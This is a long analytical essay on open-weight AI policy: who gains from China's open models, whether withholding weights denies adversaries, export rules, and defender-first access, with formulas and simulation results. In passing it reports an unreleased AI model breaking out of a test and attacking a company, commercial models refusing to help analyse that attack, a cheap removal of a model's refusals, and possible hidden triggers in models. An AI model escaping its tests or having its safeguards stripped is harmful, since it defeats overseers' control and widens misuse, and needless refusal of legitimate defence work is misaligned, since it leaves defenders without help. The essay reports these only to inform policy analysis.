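Finally, a free model can hurt competitors that charge. Competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves little to pay for training it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Economic Warfare & Chinese AI* goes too far when it argues that an open model as good as a closed one destroys the scarcity that lets the closed developer charge a premium, and that the price difference falls to zero. Somebody still has to pay for inference compute, and Moonshot charges for K3 although the weights are free.

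### What its country gets, and what everyone gets

People who defend open release often list cheaper AI, faster research and better defences as benefits to the developer's country. These benefits are real, but other countries share most of them. As Bostrom points out, one person's use of software doesn't prevent anyone else's, so free release lets everyone have it at little more than the cost of running it. In July 2026, for example, the American company Hugging Face used an open model that a Chinese developer had paid to train to defend itself against an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken out of a test. Rogin and Frankel quote Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who said that safety limits on commercial models blocked this kind of security work.

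Defence use is a doubtful reason to publish a model's weights. A country's armed forces may well want a model they can run on isolated machines, but the developer can give them the weights privately. Publication helps smaller contractors and universities, at home and abroad, that would never get private access.

Other gains are harder for a rival to share. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their hardware for. Luong thinks the larger benefit will come through manufacturing. As Chinese factories and robots use open models, they produce specialised data about physical work, which American developers can't easily obtain. A country may also influence technical standards if other people usually build their products on its models. The White House's AI Action Plan made this case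 in 2025, saying that open models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value".

### Could openness tighten the race?

Bostrom worries mainly about the end of a race to build extremely capable AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the leader. Suppose the leader needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can do the work and stay ahead if its lead is eight months, but if its lead is only four, it must skip some of the work or let a less careful competitor overtake it. A leader with a small lead faces a similar choice about safety measures that slow its system down. Having more competitors also makes it harder for all of them to agree to wait.

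Amodei made a similar argument in September 2026. In the passage that Qian quotes, he says that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states. So open release has a drawback for the leading country if it shortens that lead, even if the country's own firms and researchers benefit.

The warning applies less strongly to weights than to the ideas Bostrom had in mind, because developers learn little from weights about how to build the next model. Publishing K3 didn't bring Moonshot any closer to the American leaders. It could help other developers who start from K3 or train on its answers, and so add competitors. Bostrom also observes that shared algorithms make computing power more decisive. By that reasoning, openness about methods should favour the United States, which has far more computing power than China. Bostrom considers openness's effect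 on who ends up with power ambiguous, partly because a small group could still win by adding one last insight to shared ideas.

### American firms on Chinese models

China's open models are the best available test of who benefits from open release. In this case, the adversary is the United States. American companies use the models widely, and Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, have had to explain their use of them to Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) examined the three companies for seven months and published their findings on 20 November.

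Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer.

DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. The total could be as little as $125,000, though it may be much higher.

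Anysphere gained the most obvious head start, building its Composer 2 model by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Going by the similar-sized run for Switzerland's Apertus, K2.5's final training run would have cost about $12 million. The whole research effort would have cost roughly $50 million to $100 million if Moonshot splits its computing between final training runs and other research as MiniMax or Zhipu does. Anysphere avoided nearly all of that expense. SpaceX bought the company in August at an implied value of $60 billion, although a good coding model was only part of what it was buying.

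Moonshot got little publicity at first. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports the committees' finding that Composer 2's origin became known only when an independent developer identified the model it was built on.

Without K2.5, Anysphere would probably have started from another open model, so it gained much less from that release than from having open models available in general. Most of the best alternatives were also Chinese. Bot Mutiny says the top American open model came tenth in a ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones.

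### How much cheaper are they?

The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren's (2026) Lawfare column. Estimates vary widely depending on which models are compared. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* reports an 89-fold gap between Claude Opus 4.8, at $25 per million output tokens, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, at $0.28, but these models aren't close substitutes. OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models, says Chinese open models typically cost 60 to 90% less than the American flagships, which makes the flagships 2.5 to ten times as expensive.

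K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, so the price gap is narrower for a strong Chinese model, and it may reverse when measured by the cost of a finished job. AlphaSense, a market research platform, tested models on 246 financial analysis tasks, according to Asia Times. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 20% higher than K3 on quality and cost roughly 13% less on the median task. Opus 4.8 scored 13% higher than K3 and cost about half as much. If output accounted for most of the cost, K3 must have used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 4.8 at the listed prices.

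This was one kind of work, and firms that need millions of simple summaries will get different results. A company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't pay the listed price, and Uren notes that the committees didn't estimate what it pays instead. Open models also have attractions besides price. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", since a customer can't retrain them freely on its own data.

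### What China got in return

Chinese developers have won a large share of the traffic that outsiders can measure, and they won it quickly.

| Period | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Chinese open models in a study by OpenRouter and an investment firm | Nearly 30% |
| Summer 2026 | Chinese models' tokens on OpenRouter | Close to 60% |
| August 2026 | American requests on OpenRouter going to open models from any country | 60%, mostly Chinese |
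| 5–11 October 2026 | Chinese models' tokens on OpenRouter | At least 50% |
| Year to November 2026 | Chinese models' downloads from the leading model-sharing site | 41% |

The first figure comes from Shah (2025), *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The second comes from Rogin and Frankel, who say it was almost triple the share in January.

Some governments have paid for models built on Chinese ones. Japan's national AI programme, Geniac, helped fund Rakuten AI 3.0, which was the country's largest model when it came out in March 2026. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected the model's configuration files found it was built on DeepSeek V3. The Japanese company Abeja used Qwen for another Geniac model, and Singapore's SEA-LION team has used Qwen for its flagship model.

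Such adoption gives China some influence, but perhaps less than the word "foundation" implies. SEA-LION's team built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma before switching to Qwen when that suited it better, and it could switch again. A country that has the weights can also keep using them if relations with Beijing worsen, though it would have to do without the next version.

China has used the models in diplomacy too. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that Beijing's attempt to lead on AI governance would attract little support without models that people around the world already use.

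The financial gains from open release are less impressive. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, points out that Chinese developers often earn nothing directly from overseas traffic, because the platforms that host their models take the profits. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and are supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Some developers have begun to change their terms, with new licences that require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term viability of their business strategies uncertain.

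China may also benefit when American developers earn less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued after K3's debut that the model put pressure on American prices, valuations and spending on data centres. Some technology shares fell that month. The United States is exposed to such shocks because AI-related shares produced roughly 80% of its stock market gains in 2025, according to Rogin and Frankel. But share prices reflect investors' guesses about future profits, so a fall doesn't show that a developer has lost customers.

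### What the traffic figures leave out

OpenRouter's figures are widely quoted because they are public. Sinolytics notes that the platform's users are disproportionately independent developers and small companies that care about cost. A bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in the data, so the figures probably overstate China's share of all AI use. They also leave out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines, as Airbnb does. The committees warn that spending on services like OpenRouter could "drastically understate" how widely Americans use Chinese models, but nobody knows which omission is larger.

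Reported usage figures may overstate the lead of Chinese models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, gives 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models in one October week, 18.97 trillion for American ones and 172 trillion for all models. That leaves about 66 trillion unexplained. The five leading Chinese models alone account for 81.82 trillion, so the national totals probably cover only the ten most popular models. If so, the ratio of more than four to one applies only to those ten, and the full national totals could be much closer.

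Tokens are also a poor measure of value. A model that needs three times as many tokens for a task gets three times the share of traffic. Free offers distort the totals further. After Tencent and Nvidia each made a model free, total volume on OpenRouter rose by about 150% in a week.

In a later week, DeepSeek's newest model processed 100 trillion tokens and Claude Opus 5.5 processed 6.55 trillion, according to *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. The DeepSeek model cost about $0.0094 per million input tokens and $0.65 per million output tokens. If 5% of the tokens were output, a share assumed here for illustration, customers paid about $4.1 million, and more than 40 hosting companies competed for that money. With the same output share and Opus 4.8's price, Opus 5.5's output alone would have brought in $8.2 million, so Anthropic's model could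 have earned twice as much from a fifteenth of the tokens.

### The committees' warning

The two House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be worse, since companies can download, modify and rename them until nobody remembers where they came from. Composer 2 supports this last point.

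Their evidence suggests, however, that the models are fairly easy to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch almost immediately in most other cases. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Neither company describes a process close to the years that carriers needed to replace Huawei's equipment, though three firms with strong engineers may not be typical.

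The committees also say that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part of their case "a bit handwavy" because the same could be true of any AI system, and companies should take precautions regardless of who made the model. DoorDash says it treats everything its models propose as untrusted.

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* that safety depends on who owns and runs the server. This is a good answer to the fear that customer data will reach China, but it doesn't address flaws in the model itself, which would be present even on an American server. Bot Mutiny says the committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects. Chris McGuire, a former National Security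 Council official, raises the possibility that a trigger could later activate hidden behaviour, but he doesn't point to a known case.

The committees also found that somebody cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% for an estimated $4,400. That matters a great deal for what attackers can do, but it is a different danger from Airbnb's use of Qwen, because attackers can download Zhipu's model either way.

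Uren and the committees both support a national programme to build better American open models with public computing power and government customers, and they discuss this remedy more than any other. The committees also suggest giving American open developers lawful access to frontier models for training, which would amount to authorised distillation. Uren expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate that idea.

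### Who pays for the next model?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, stated the main financial objection to open models in a July 2026 post. Frontier developers raise billions of dollars for computing because investors expect to earn it back. Ball argued that if everybody used models they mostly didn't pay for, nobody could finance further progress at the frontier, and the state would end up providing AI as a public service. Mint reports that he was speaking for himself, and that the White House adviser David Sacks took the post as a confession of a strategy to capture regulators. Sacks questioned Ball's motives but didn't rebut his argument.

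Economists have debated a more general version of this question for decades. Bostrom describes a trade-off in which free access gets existing technology to more people, while the prospect of monopoly profits encourages firms to invent new technology. Society could still benefit overall if openness slowed progress only slightly. He also argues that one developer's decision to publish weakens incentives less than a rule requiring everyone to be open, though he cites an economic model in which even a charitable gift of technology can displace enough commercial research to slow growth.

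The Chinese companies' losses partly support Ball's argument, because these companies haven't shown that giving models away can pay for training them. But he describes a world where free models replace almost all paid ones, which hasn't happened. A model that trails by several months costs less to train than the leader did, and customers with hard problems still have reason to pay for the best. Free models mainly threaten the income that closed developers make from easier work. Nvidia can also use chip sales to fund open models, as it does with its Nemotron series, although it would then have some influence over what gets built.

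A company's interest in open release can change, as Meta's did. Meta gave away its Llama models for years, which it could afford because it earned its money from advertising. In April 2026 it replaced Llama with Muse Spark and did not release the weights. In August it partly reversed course with an open model, Muse Glimmer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives Muse Glimmer as an example of a model small enough for a personal device. Google and OpenAI also publish smaller models and sell access to their best, and by November Alibaba was withholding its flagship too. Releasing only lesser models lets a company keep the customers who pay most, while the free models attract developers and recruits. It also gives a rival state very little, because the published model is usually behind what the rival already has.

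### Did China gain more than the United States?

Americans have probably saved more money from China's open models than Chinese developers have earned from Americans. But some of those savings are American developers' losses, so the comparison doesn't show which country gained more. In a made-up example, an American developer charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 to produce them, while a customer could run an equally good Chinese model on its own machines for $2 per million.

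| Customer who adopts the Chinese model | Customer saves or gains | American developer loses | Net effect on the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| American who used the American model | $8 | $6 | +$2 |
| American who would pay at most $5, so used nothing | $3 | $0 | +$3 |
| Foreigner who used the American model | $8, outside the United States | $6 | −$6 |

The Chinese developer receives nothing in any row. The United States gains when its own companies adopt the model, though by much less than the price difference suggests, and loses when foreigners switch to it. Leaving aside people who previously used nothing, the United States loses overall if foreigners account for more than a quarter of the switching. The table also treats the American developer's lost $6 like any other money. If that $6 would have paid for research that kept the United States ahead, the loss matters more than its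 size suggests.

China's gain in influence is easier to attribute to openness. Many foreign companies would have hesitated to send their customers' data to a service in China, so closed Chinese models would probably have had far fewer users abroad. But Qian warns against treating the popularity of open models as progress at the frontier, and the traffic data contain no evidence that this popularity has shortened China's lag.

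Better data could settle much of this. American companies would have to disclose how much they run open models on their own machines and what they would otherwise have used. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to report the foreign customers they lost to Chinese models separately from those they lost to each other. Alibaba would have to report its cloud sales to Qwen users, and DeepSeek and Moonshot would have to report which outside improvements they put into later models. Cursor could soon provide some evidence. If it does replace its Chinese models, its costs and code quality before and after the change would show what those models had been worth to the company.

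## Does withholding a model keep it from adversaries?

A country that keeps its models closed gives up many benefits of open release, partly in the belief that hostile states and groups won't get the models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected that belief in an open letter of July 2024, when Meta was still giving away Llama. He argued that America's adversaries are good at espionage, that a model that fits on a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that most technology companies are badly placed to prevent the theft. In his view, if every American model were closed, a few big companies and hostile governments would have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would miss out. He also thought closed development made the United States less likely to lead at all.

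### Would they steal it anyway?

RAND warned that companies were investing too little in protecting their weights, which supports Zuckerberg's low opinion of their security. But weak security doesn't make theft certain, and nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model. Even if an adversary does steal a model, it may get it months later than if the developer had published it.

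Suppose a rival state would need L months to match a model by itself. Its spies have a probability p of stealing the model, and they succeed s months after the developer could have published it. Theft then saves the rival p(L − s) months on average, while immediate publication would have saved it all L months. Withholding the model therefore denies the rival

L − p(L − s) months

on average. The table takes L as seven months and uses invented values for the rest.

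| Chance of theft | Delay before theft | Months denied to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | 0 |
| Certain | 3 months | 3.0 |
| 50% | 3 months | 5.0 |
| 10% | 3 months | 6.6 |

Withholding is useless against this rival only if theft is certain and immediate. That could happen, since a spy may steal a model before its planned release date. But the chance of theft depends on the developer's security, so Zuckerberg's complaint about security is as much a reason to guard the weights better as to publish them.

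A stolen model also reaches far fewer people than a released one, and criminal gangs and terrorist groups usually get nothing from the theft. In his letter, Zuckerberg mentions hostile governments as the ones who would have the closed models anyway, and his argument about espionage hardly applies to weaker adversaries.

Closed models have another advantage, unrelated to delay, which is that hackers who use a hosted model leave records with its developer. OpenAI told the American government that it had cut off several state-linked groups using ChatGPT for cyber operations, and that it couldn't have done so if they had been running the weights on their own machines.

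Withholding a model also harms American start-ups and universities, but less than Zuckerberg's description suggests, because they can still pay to use a closed model. They lose the ability to retrain it and run it privately, which they sometimes need to do. Hugging Face needed to run one itself after the July 2026 break-in, when commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack. It used a Chinese model, which Commey identifies as GLM 5.2, on its own servers. With American weights withheld, Hugging Face had a model to use only because a Chinese developer had published one.

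The prediction about American leadership has held up poorly so far. More than two years later, the best American models are closed and still months ahead of the best open ones. Zuckerberg has since said that the risks of superintelligence might require Meta to be careful about what it publishes (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*). His caution doesn't refute his argument about spies, but it suggests that he no longer thought the argument settled the matter.

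### What certain theft would prove

Commey's model of release, whose basic version treats the wait for a substitute as random, can show how far the "stolen anyway" argument goes. It compares broad release with controlled access, in which people use the model through its developer and the weights stay private. The faster an adversary gets substitutes, the less harm control prevents. If control is better against an adversary that would never get a substitute, and release is better against one that gets a substitute at once, then at some rate in between the two policies are equally good. Proposition 3 gives that rate as

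λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the discount rate. The quantity θ is a ratio. Its top is society's net loss from release if the adversary would otherwise never have got the capability. Its bottom is all the discounted harm the adversary would do by having the capability from the start.

With Commey's ρ of 0.35 and an invented θ of 0.6, λ* is 0.525 per year. Release is then better if the adversary would otherwise wait less than about 23 months on average for the model. If θ is 0.9, release is better only if that average wait is under four months.

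If θ is 1 or more, no rate of theft is fast enough to justify release, even if Zuckerberg is completely right about Chinese spies. This happens when the added misuse by opportunists, plus the harm from never being able to recall the model, is at least as large as everything that defenders and other users gain. If θ is zero or less, release is better even against an adversary that would never have got the model, so supporters of release don't need the argument about theft. That argument decides the question only when θ is between 0 and 1, and nobody has measured θ for a real model.

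The proposition also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the adversary's capability. If the last improvement is what makes a catastrophe possible, the threshold would be different.

### What American officials decided

The ENFORCE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2024, would have given the Commerce Department clearer authority to require licences for exporting AI systems, but it didn't become law.

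That July the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, recommended that the government monitor open models instead of restricting them. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a section of its report, warned that hostile countries could use American weights to improve their armed forces and intelligence services, perhaps substantially. It also warned that these countries could put the money they saved on training into better products or other technologies.

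But NTIA counted much the same saving as a benefit when it went to friendly countries. It expected that a country able to download a good American model would be less inclined to pay for its own AI industry, and would therefore stay within an American ecosystem. In principle this could apply to China too, though Chinese developers kept building their own models while Llama was free.

Open weights would spare hostile countries the chips needed to train a model, but running many copies takes thousands more. NTIA therefore went too far in suggesting that these countries could avoid the investment in chips. The agency did acknowledge that it is "unknown" how much risk open models add in military and intelligence research, and how much American open models support AI development in hostile countries. It also noted that some state hackers had used closed models although open ones were available.

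Six months later, the Biden administration issued an export rule in its last week, without having resolved this uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced the first American controls on model weights, which applied to closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That is about 17 times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Kimi K2.5. Exporters would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, although companies from the United States and 17 allies and partners could have deployed them in most countries without one. The bureau also planned security conditions for storing the most advanced weights, which would have addressed Zuckerberg's complaint more directly than publishing the weights would.

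The rule exempted open models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule would not "in any way inhibit" the publication of weights. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in India, but could have published the same weights for anyone to download without one. According to *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the legal reason is that American export regulations don't cover published technology. The exemption is therefore weak evidence of whether officials thought open models were harmless.

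### A threshold tied to the best open model

The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. According to ArentFox Schiff, it measured strength by training computation. If C is the number of operations behind the most advanced published model, the rule would have controlled closed models trained with at least

max(10²⁶, C) operations

A company could also retrain an open model and keep the result closed without coming under the rule, as long as the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of C, whichever was higher. The values of C in this table are invented.

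| Operations behind the best open model | Controls on closed models begin at | Extra training allowed on an open model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

As in the months formula, an adversary gains nothing from a model that is no better than one it can download.

Training computation is a poor way to apply the rule, however. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 in ability with about an eleventh of the computation, according to a speculative estimate. The same estimate puts GPT-5 at roughly 6 × 10²⁵ operations, so the rule wouldn't have controlled one of the best closed models of 2025. A large but inefficient training run for an open model would have raised the threshold for everyone, and closed models with much better abilities could have gone uncontrolled.

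Like any comparison with what is already available, the threshold would not have required anyone to consider what all the releases together gave adversaries. One company's open release would have freed other companies' closed models from control. ArentFox Schiff mentions no requirement that the open model be American, so a sufficiently large Chinese release might have relaxed an American control.

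This was never tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it planned to rescind the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that a formal notice was still to follow and that officials had been told not to enforce the rule in the meantime.

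### What Washington was considering in 2026

Since then the United States has mostly tried to restrict chips, though not very consistently. In January 2026 the government began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to eligible Chinese buyers case by case. Its default had been to refuse them.

The United States has also hesitated to punish Chinese developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel had made its decision the year before, according to *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper's account of a Reuters report. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing such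 lists to suppress Chinese companies. After K3 came out in July, Semafor reported that the United States was threatening sanctions on Chinese AI firms and Beijing was vowing to retaliate.

The administration added seven companies to the list in late November over chips, not models. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the seven include a Singapore unit of Alibaba, which denies diverting restricted chips. A listed company needs a licence to buy advanced American technology. Listing DeepSeek could therefore delay its next model, but couldn't take back weights people have already downloaded.

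Members of Congress have also proposed bills to penalise foreign companies that distil American models without permission. Distillation is one of the main ways to get round withheld weights, so stopping it would make withholding more effective. The bills would do less about models that Chinese developers have already distilled and published.

On 12 June, in the most drastic American restriction of the year, the Commerce Department used export controls against two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days. R Street Institute says this helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off American AI. Zhipu published GLM 5.2 the day after the order, and its founder publicly regretted the restriction on frontier models. Zhipu must have finished the model before the order, so the order can at most have brought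 it more attention. R Street gives no figures for customers who switched, though its worry about reliability is reasonable.

### Open releases on a schedule

More than 270 companies and groups had signed the industry's July letter in favour of open weights by early August, but American releases remain voluntary and irregular. The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade to make them predictable. Congress would give American developers the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight versions of their models on a fixed schedule, after independent evaluators had checked each one for danger.

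The institute admits that a suitable model would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives and safe enough to publish, without giving away the developer's intellectual property. It thinks such models exist, but only within a narrow range.

The months formula shows why it's narrow. Suppose the best Chinese open model is five months behind the frontier. An American model eight months behind gives adversaries nothing, but most users who want the best open model will still choose the Chinese one. An American model four months behind will attract those users, but it will also put any criminal group that can run it one month further ahead than the Chinese model would. Winning users back from China may be worth giving adversaries that month. Developers could also avoid giving it to them by publishing models that beat the Chinese ones at ordinary work but not at hacking or biology, or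 that run on much cheaper hardware.

### What if China closes its models?

Withholding an American model achieves less when a Chinese developer publishes one nearly as good, so the value of withholding depends partly on whether China keeps allowing such releases. The Wire China wrote in July that open models had suited both Beijing and the country's AI industry, but that limits might now be necessary.

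Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the Chinese government already watches its internet closely and could probably trace anyone who used a model to organise opposition. He thinks a ban is more likely to follow cyberattacks on Chinese systems or a demonstration that someone could make a pathogen with a model's help. Chinese officials may also feel they have time, because American developers are ahead and should meet new dangers first. China can watch what happens and stop a release if necessary.

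Under the abandoned American rule, the threshold rose with the best published model, and a closed model below that threshold needed no licence. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's October draft would instead restrict core technology for models that rank among the world's top ten. A model could be in the top ten and still be no better than one an adversary could download from somebody else.

If the adversary is the United States, a Chinese ban on open releases would deny it very little, because the American government can use better closed models. The ban would matter more to criminals and smaller states. They could still use K3, but it would fall further behind the frontier. If K3 was five months behind when China stopped publishing, and nobody else released a better open model, the best open model would be 17 months behind a year later. If an American developer then released a model two months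 behind the frontier, a weaker actor would gain up to 15 months of progress, compared with three before the ban. American developers would therefore have a stronger reason to withhold their weights after a Chinese ban.

### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can let selected defenders use a model first, instead of publishing it or keeping it from everyone. Those defenders can then repair their systems before attackers have anything comparable.

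Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. The model had found hundreds of flaws in the Firefox browser and decades-old ones in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave a small number of organisations access through Project Glasswing, and later released a less dangerous version to the public.

OpenAI divided access differently with GPT-6 Astra, which it announced on 1 September as its first model to reach the critical level of cyber risk under its own safety rules. The version it sells refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. Most customers get the model's other abilities immediately, but the defenders' head start lasts only as long as OpenAI's safeguards work. Neither company has published its model's weights, so both models are still in what Commey calls a defender-first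 window, the period before the weights are publicly released.

R Street argues that withholding Mythos Preview kept its abilities from others for only a few weeks. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got results comparable to Mythos's on the same programs by making several older open models work together. The Japanese developer Sakana AI also said that its own similar system matched Mythos. This is good evidence that the ability to find flaws had already spread. But the security firms knew that Anthropic had found flaws in those programs, which makes the search easier. The ability to carry out a whole attack seems harder to reproduce, since Kimi K3 did not get nearly as far as the best American systems in the July tests by the British and American institutes.

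Webster adds that a skilled security team found the flaws using Anthropic's computing power as well as a new model. An attacker with only the weights might find far fewer. But many defenders also lack such a team, and they have to fix the flaws they find.

Proposition 5 in Commey's model gives the chance that a defender finishes in time. Suppose selected defenders put protection in place at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the developer publishes the model after τ years. At any moment t during the window, the adversary still has no substitute with probability e^(−λt), and the defender finishes around then with probability density μe^(−μt). Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives

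μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries take three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The chance of a real head start is then only 11%. A longer window hardly helps, because even with an endless one the chance is one in nine, still about 11%. The other rows in the table use the same formula, with Commey's baseline rate for quick defenders and an average adversary wait of seven months, the upper end of AISI's July 2026 range for open models.

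| Defender's average time | Adversary's average wait | Window | Chance of a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |
| 24 months | 7 months | 12 months | 20% |
| 4.8 months | 7 months | 12 months | 58% |
| 4.8 months | 7 months | 3 months | 39% |

Having quick defenders instead of slow ones raises the chance far more than a longer window could. Commey therefore wants developers to end the window when defenders have tested their patches and protected important systems, instead of on a fixed date. In July 2026 the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check flaws found with AI and pass them to government and infrastructure defenders. The clearinghouse has begun work, but the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repairs the flaws, so we can't tell what μ is.

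The 11% is an underestimate of the value of early access in one respect, because a defender who finishes after the adversary has found a substitute is exposed for a while but is still protected against later attacks. But Commey leaves out leaks by the selected defenders, and Mistral lost a model that way in 2024.

Companies outside the chosen group can end up worse off than before if attackers find a substitute first. For emergencies like the one at Hugging Face, Commey suggests that important operators keep a vetted model on their own machines, or that developers let identified responders bypass the usual refusals. Either measure would help defenders without requiring developers to publish the weights.

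### What Commey's simulations can tell us

Commey also compares four complete policies by computer: permanent control, a defender-first window followed by publication, immediate publication with safety training, and immediate publication with almost no restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove safety training, but it may still deter casual ones.

With the baseline values, the defender-first window does slightly better than safeguarded publication. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but this is close to Commey's two-year maximum, so it isn't a recommendation. Commey then varied thirteen of the model's inputs, including how fast adversaries find substitutes and how much opportunistic misuse a release causes. The reference set covers 2,048 combinations of these values, and the last column shows the results with wider ranges for every input.

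| Policy | Best in the reference set | Best with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Publication with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then publication | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Permanent control | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Publication with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% in the first row is the share of tested combinations in which publication with safeguards was the best policy, not the probability that it is best. Commey spread the combinations evenly over ranges chosen to illustrate the mechanisms, and nobody knows how likely each combination is in reality. The shares also depend on those ranges. Permanent control's share was 7.7% with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The defender-first window won in 642 combinations, but in 118 of them it was almost tied with another policy.

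Two of the assumptions favour publication. In every combination, the open policies have larger general benefits, such as privacy and competition, than control does. Permanent control wins 31.5% of the time when this advantage is small and 6.5% when it is large.

The baseline also assumes that removable safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. That may be too optimistic, since somebody stripped most of the refusals from Zhipu's newest model for an estimated $4,400. Once someone publishes a stripped copy, casual attackers can download it without any skill.
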